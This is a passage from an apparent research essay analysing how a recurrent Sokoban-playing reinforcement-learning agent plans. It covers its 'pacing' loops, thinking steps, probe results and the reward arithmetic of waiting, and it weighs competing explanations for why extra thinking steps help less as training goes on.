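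The reversal at 16 layers may come from a difficulty in training. Anokhin and colleagues note that learning through many recurrent layers can be harder, and the solve rates of their 16-layer recurrent networks varied a good deal between seeds. The comparison may also favour the recurrent version more generally, because part of a ConvLSTM manages memory and has little use when the memory is reset. Anokhin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a simpler kind of layer, where the recurrent version differed only by one extra connection from the previous move. The recurrent networks again needed fewer layers to reach their best performance.

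These networks also learned quickly. The best one solved 98.7% of unfiltered levels after 50 million steps, while the FAR.AI network solved 95.4% after 100 million. Anokhin and colleagues cite an earlier replication in which a DRC(3,3) solved 91.3% after 50 million steps. These differences are another reason not to match checkpoints from different runs by step count.

### Equal skill with different plans

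Anokhin and colleagues also used Bush and colleagues' probing method to compare how quickly networks with different numbers of layers form plans. They chose the best of three seeds for each design and measured *recall*, the share of the player's future steps that the probe finds. To make the comparison fair, they set each probe's threshold so that about 93% of its predictions were correct.

The two-layer and four-layer networks had almost the same solve rate, but the four-layer network started with a more complete plan. The two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. The one-layer and eight-layer networks also had similar solve rates, but the eight-layer network started with a more complete plan and the one-layer network never quite caught up.

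The two-layer and four-layer networks are equally skilled, so they should gain about the same from a pause if the gain depends on skill alone. If it depends on how much of the plan is missing at the first move, the two-layer network should gain more. Nobody has run this comparison, which would need only the trained networks and a few thousand medium levels.

The probe results may understate how much a slow start hurts performance. Anokhin and colleagues measured recall only on the 906 test levels that all four networks solved. This excludes every level that a network made unsolvable with an early push because its plan was incomplete, and a pause should help most on those levels.

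## Why the gain shrinks on medium levels

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the gain slowly declines on medium levels because the network's rules of thumb improve during training, so fewer of these levels need extra thought. They also suggest that the network gets better at recognizing the levels that still do, and gives itself time to think on those by *pacing*, which means moving in a loop without touching a box. Extra thinking steps at the start would then add less, because the network either doesn't need the time or would have taken it anyway.

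These are two separate claims, and nearly all of the evidence concerns the second.

### Walking in circles

On one medium level, the fully trained DRC(3,3) walks down the board, up, down again, and then back and forth between two squares before it pushes anything, and then it solves the level. With six thinking steps, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

To see how common this is, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran the network on the held-out medium levels and recorded each time the game returned to an earlier state. After they removed loops that only repeated the states of another loop, 13,702 remained. If the run covered all 50,000 levels, that is about one loop for every four levels.

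Most of the loops start within the first five steps. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports a median start at step 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority start much later. If loops were spread evenly over a 30-move solution, only about a sixth would start in the first five steps.

The researchers then gave the network thinking steps and counted the loops in its first five moves. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of the loops, compared with about 60% for the smaller DRC(1,1). Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take this difference as a sign that more of DRC(1,1)'s loops are accidental. That may be right, but each thinking step also gives DRC(1,1) only a ninth as many layer updates, so six steps may have given it too little computation to replace the loops.

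### Swapping loops for thinking steps

In the most direct experiment, the researchers replaced the loops one at a time. When the network was about to walk a loop of $N$ moves, they gave it $N$ thinking steps instead, which take the same number of ticks.

In at least 60% of levels, the game then went through exactly the same states as before for at least 30 moves. This is a demanding test because the median solution on the training levels is 30 moves long. No new loop began in the step right after the pause in 86.74% of cases, and none began during the next $N$ steps in 82.39%.

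So walking in a loop usually gives the network nothing it wouldn't get from standing still. *Pacing Outside the Box* goes further and says the 82.39% figure confirms that the network uses the loops to form a plan. The swap shows that the ticks during a loop can do the same job as thinking steps, but not that the network loops in order to get those ticks.

Probe measurements also suggest that the network's plan improves faster inside loops than outside them. On hard levels, the F1 score of the probe for box directions rose by 0.96 percentage points per step inside loops and 0.60 outside them. On medium levels, the increases were 1.40 and 0.84 points. The steps outside loops came from the same points in time on levels where the network was not looping, so the difference isn't just due to plans improving fastest early in a level.

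The matching doesn't make the levels comparable, though. If the network loops mostly on levels where its plan is still poor, those plans have more room to improve and might have improved just as fast if the player had walked somewhere useful instead.

### Loops without a purpose

Pacing could also arise without the network representing that it needs time. Suppose the network always moves towards whichever box its current plan puts first. If the plan changes after two moves, the player turns round, and if it changes back, the player has walked a loop. The plan would still improve during these loops, and thinking steps would still remove them, because the plan would settle before the first move.

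Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built a level where this seems to happen. The player starts between two equally good paths, takes three steps to the right, returns to the start and goes left. When the researchers wrote arrows for one path into the network's state, the player followed that path without the detour.

Some loops are failures. On one training level, the network keeps putting a box on a target, taking it off and replacing it with another box that needs the same target. More time in this loop doesn't help. Such cases are reportedly rare.

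They also used a linear probe to look for a signal in the network that marks when it is pacing. The probe's F1 was only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes", and they conclude that the network probably doesn't represent whether it is in a loop. But they left the first five steps of each level, when most loops start, out of the probes' training data, so the result is weak evidence about the loops that matter most here.

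Which account is right may not matter much for the decline in the gain, because accidental loops also give the network extra ticks before its first push. During training, however, useful pacing should become better targeted as it is rewarded, whereas loops from an unsettled plan should become rarer as the network plans faster.

### A cheaper way to stand still

The FAR.AI agent normally has four actions, one for each direction, so it has to keep choosing moves while it thinks. (It can stay in place by walking into a wall if it is next to one, but the penalty is the same as for any other move.) Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave it a fifth action that leaves the player in place, and retrained the network for 800 million steps with three random seeds. The penalty for the new action was between 0.05 and 0.1 points, compared with 0.1 for a move.

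The retrained networks replaced many of the loops with standing still. This is better evidence for deliberate waiting than the earlier experiments provided, because an agent that needs time to think has more reason to stand still than one that keeps switching between two boxes. That reason is stronger if standing still is penalized less than walking.

An agent also loses the fewest points by standing still once it can no longer solve a level. With 80 moves left and a penalty of 0.05 per move, standing still saves 4 points, whether or not the agent needs time to think. Only waiting near the start of a level, where the loops used to occur, is good evidence of thinking time.

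The solve rate also fell from 70% to 60%, so the new action changed more than how the network waits. The rate may have fallen because a network that can't yet solve any levels loses the fewest points by not moving, which would slow its learning.

### The price of waiting

Even without step penalties, waiting costs the agent points through the discount. At 0.97 per step, a reward that comes six steps later keeps $0.97^6 \approx 0.83$ of its value. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of solving a level if it starts at once and $q$ its chance after a six-step wait. Ignoring step penalties and the points for single boxes, the wait pays if

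$$0.97^6\, q > p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{q}{p} > \frac{1}{0.97^6} \approx 1.20.$$

The wait has to multiply the chance of success by at least 1.20. Here is what that requires:

| Chance of solving without waiting | Chance needed after a six-step wait |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 76.6% (finished network, medium levels) | 92% |
| 95.4% (network at 100 million steps, unfiltered levels) | More than 100% |

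A six-step wait can't be worthwhile when the agent's chance of success is already above 83%, even if waiting guarantees success, but when the chance is 10%, a gain of two percentage points is enough. Training should therefore favour waiting only on hard levels. If six steps multiply the odds of success by 1.33 on every level, as in the log-odds calculation, waiting is worthwhile only where the chance is below about a third.

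To break even, an agent that waits on every level in a group needs one extra success for every five levels it would have solved anyway. On medium levels, six thinking steps give the fully trained network a net gain of one success for every 16 or 17, so always waiting would lose reward there, as it would on unfiltered levels.

A network would gain if it could wait only on levels it would otherwise fail, since waiting on those levels does little harm. This fits the idea that the network learns during training *when* to pace.

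The threshold is a little too strict, because waiting can also shorten the solution. If waiting six steps saves three moves later, the net delay is three steps and the required factor drops to 1.10. Points for single boxes raise the required factor, because an agent that fails a level usually still gets some boxes onto targets, and waiting delays those points too.

### What the larger step penalty changes

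FAR.AI's step penalty is ten times larger, so waiting reduces the agent's return more. On a level the agent would solve in 30 moves without waiting, waiting six steps first lowers the discounted return by 0.69 points at the smaller penalty and 0.89 at the larger one, nearly 30% more. These figures count only the finishing bonus and the step penalties.

However, the larger penalty also makes it more valuable to solve a level that would otherwise fail, because a failed level runs until the time limit. If that takes 105 moves, a success after a six-step wait is worth 3.4 points more than a failure at the smaller penalty and 4.3 points more at the larger one. This nearly offsets the larger loss from useless waiting, so the required factor rises only from 1.20 to 1.21, and the levels worth waiting on hardly change.

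(There is some doubt about the DeepMind figure. Guez and colleagues give their penalty as 0.01 and state that they follow the reward structure of an earlier Sokoban paper, *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the penalty is 0.1. They may have lowered it, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. Bush and colleagues also list 0.01, so the contrast with their agent doesn't depend on this.)

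The trained network doesn't seem to do any such calculation while it plays. In the path-channels paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of a planned route does not reflect the step penalty. If the penalty affects the network's pacing, it probably does so through training, by making some habits more rewarding than others.

For the gain to shrink on medium levels, the network has to plan faster or use its own waiting time better. The penalty for waiting doesn't by itself explain the smaller gain. If training only taught the network to wait less because of the penalty, it would start pushing boxes with a less complete plan, and thinking steps would help it *more*. The penalty does encourage faster planning, though, since an agent whose plan is ready by its first move has no need to wait.

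### Free time and paid time

Pacing uses up moves and loses points, while the thinking steps in the experiments do neither. Even an agent that paced perfectly would therefore skip every wait that raises its chance of success by less than a fifth. Many of those waits would still help it solve a few more levels, so pacing can shrink the gain from extra thinking steps but shouldn't remove it.

Bush and colleagues' agent, for example, could choose not to move throughout its training, at a penalty of only 0.01, and after 250 million steps it still solved more medium and hard levels with thinking steps. The DeepMind agent probably had the same option, since Guez and colleagues mention five actions in Sokoban. It gained about as much from thinking steps as the FAR.AI network.

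Agents that lose less reward by waiting don't clearly have less left to gain from extra thinking steps, though one might expect them to if pacing were the main reason for the decline. This is only weak evidence against the pacing explanation, because the step penalty barely changes which levels are worth waiting on, and the training runs differ in many other ways.

The hard levels are a bigger problem for the pacing explanation. A network that has learned when to pace should do so most on hard levels, so thinking steps should lose some of their value there too. But in the FAR.AI run, the gain on hard levels held steady or rose. The pacing explanation could still hold if hard levels need much more thought than a few moves of pacing can provide. That is possible, but it is an extra assumption that the explanation based on the percentage scale doesn't require.

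### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what should happen on medium levels from one checkpoint to the next, during the period when the gain is falling:

| Explanation | Gain in log-odds | Loops that thinking steps remove | Improvement of the plan during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less need for thought | Shrinks | Become rarer | Shrinks, because the first plan is already good |
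| Self-made thinking time | Shrinks, mainly on levels with early loops | Become more common where time helps | Stays large, because the first plan is still unfinished |
| Percentage scale | Stays the same | No particular change | No particular change |

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues propose the first two explanations together. One would increase the number of loops and the other would reduce it, so almost any change in the total would fit their account. A better test would be whether loops become concentrated on the levels that the network solves only with extra time.

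None of the three groups has published a count of loops at successive checkpoints. The pacing experiments used finished networks and the networks retrained with the extra action, and Bush and colleagues' checkpoint tests did not cover loops. Taufeeque and colleagues state in their slides that the agent learned to pace during training to get more computation, but they show loops only for the finished agent. The experiments therefore make it plausible that pacing reduces the gain at the end of training, but they do not show what caused the decline.

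The published average returns give a rough estimate of how many moves the network takes, because a solved level earns 14 points minus 0.1 per move. Assuming a failed level returns about −9.5 points, the network needed about 35 moves per solved unfiltered level at 100 million training steps and 33 at two billion. On medium levels, it needed about 53 moves at 500 million steps and 52 at two billion.

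So the network did not become slower overall, and pacing cannot have increased much unless its solutions also became much shorter. But a small increase could easily go unnoticed. A four-move loop on every fourth level would add only one move to the average, and the estimate for medium levels shifts by more than that if the assumed return for a failed level is off by half a point.

Counting loops at the saved checkpoints would be more informative, but the raw count would be misleading early in training. A player moving at random on open floor has a one in four chance of returning to its starting square after two moves. An untrained network therefore often walks in loops, and the count should fall steeply as it learns to play, before any useful pacing begins. A better measure is the share of loops that six thinking steps remove, which should be near zero for a random walker and is about 75%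 for the finished network. If the network learned to pace while the gain was falling, this share should have risen between 200 million and two billion steps of training.

To distinguish pacing from the other explanations, researchers could then split the 50,000 medium levels by whether the fully trained network loops early on them. Within each group, they could compare the gain in log-odds at 200 million training steps with the gain at the end of training. If pacing caused the decline, most of it should occur on levels with early loops. A similar decline on levels without early loops would instead point to faster planning.
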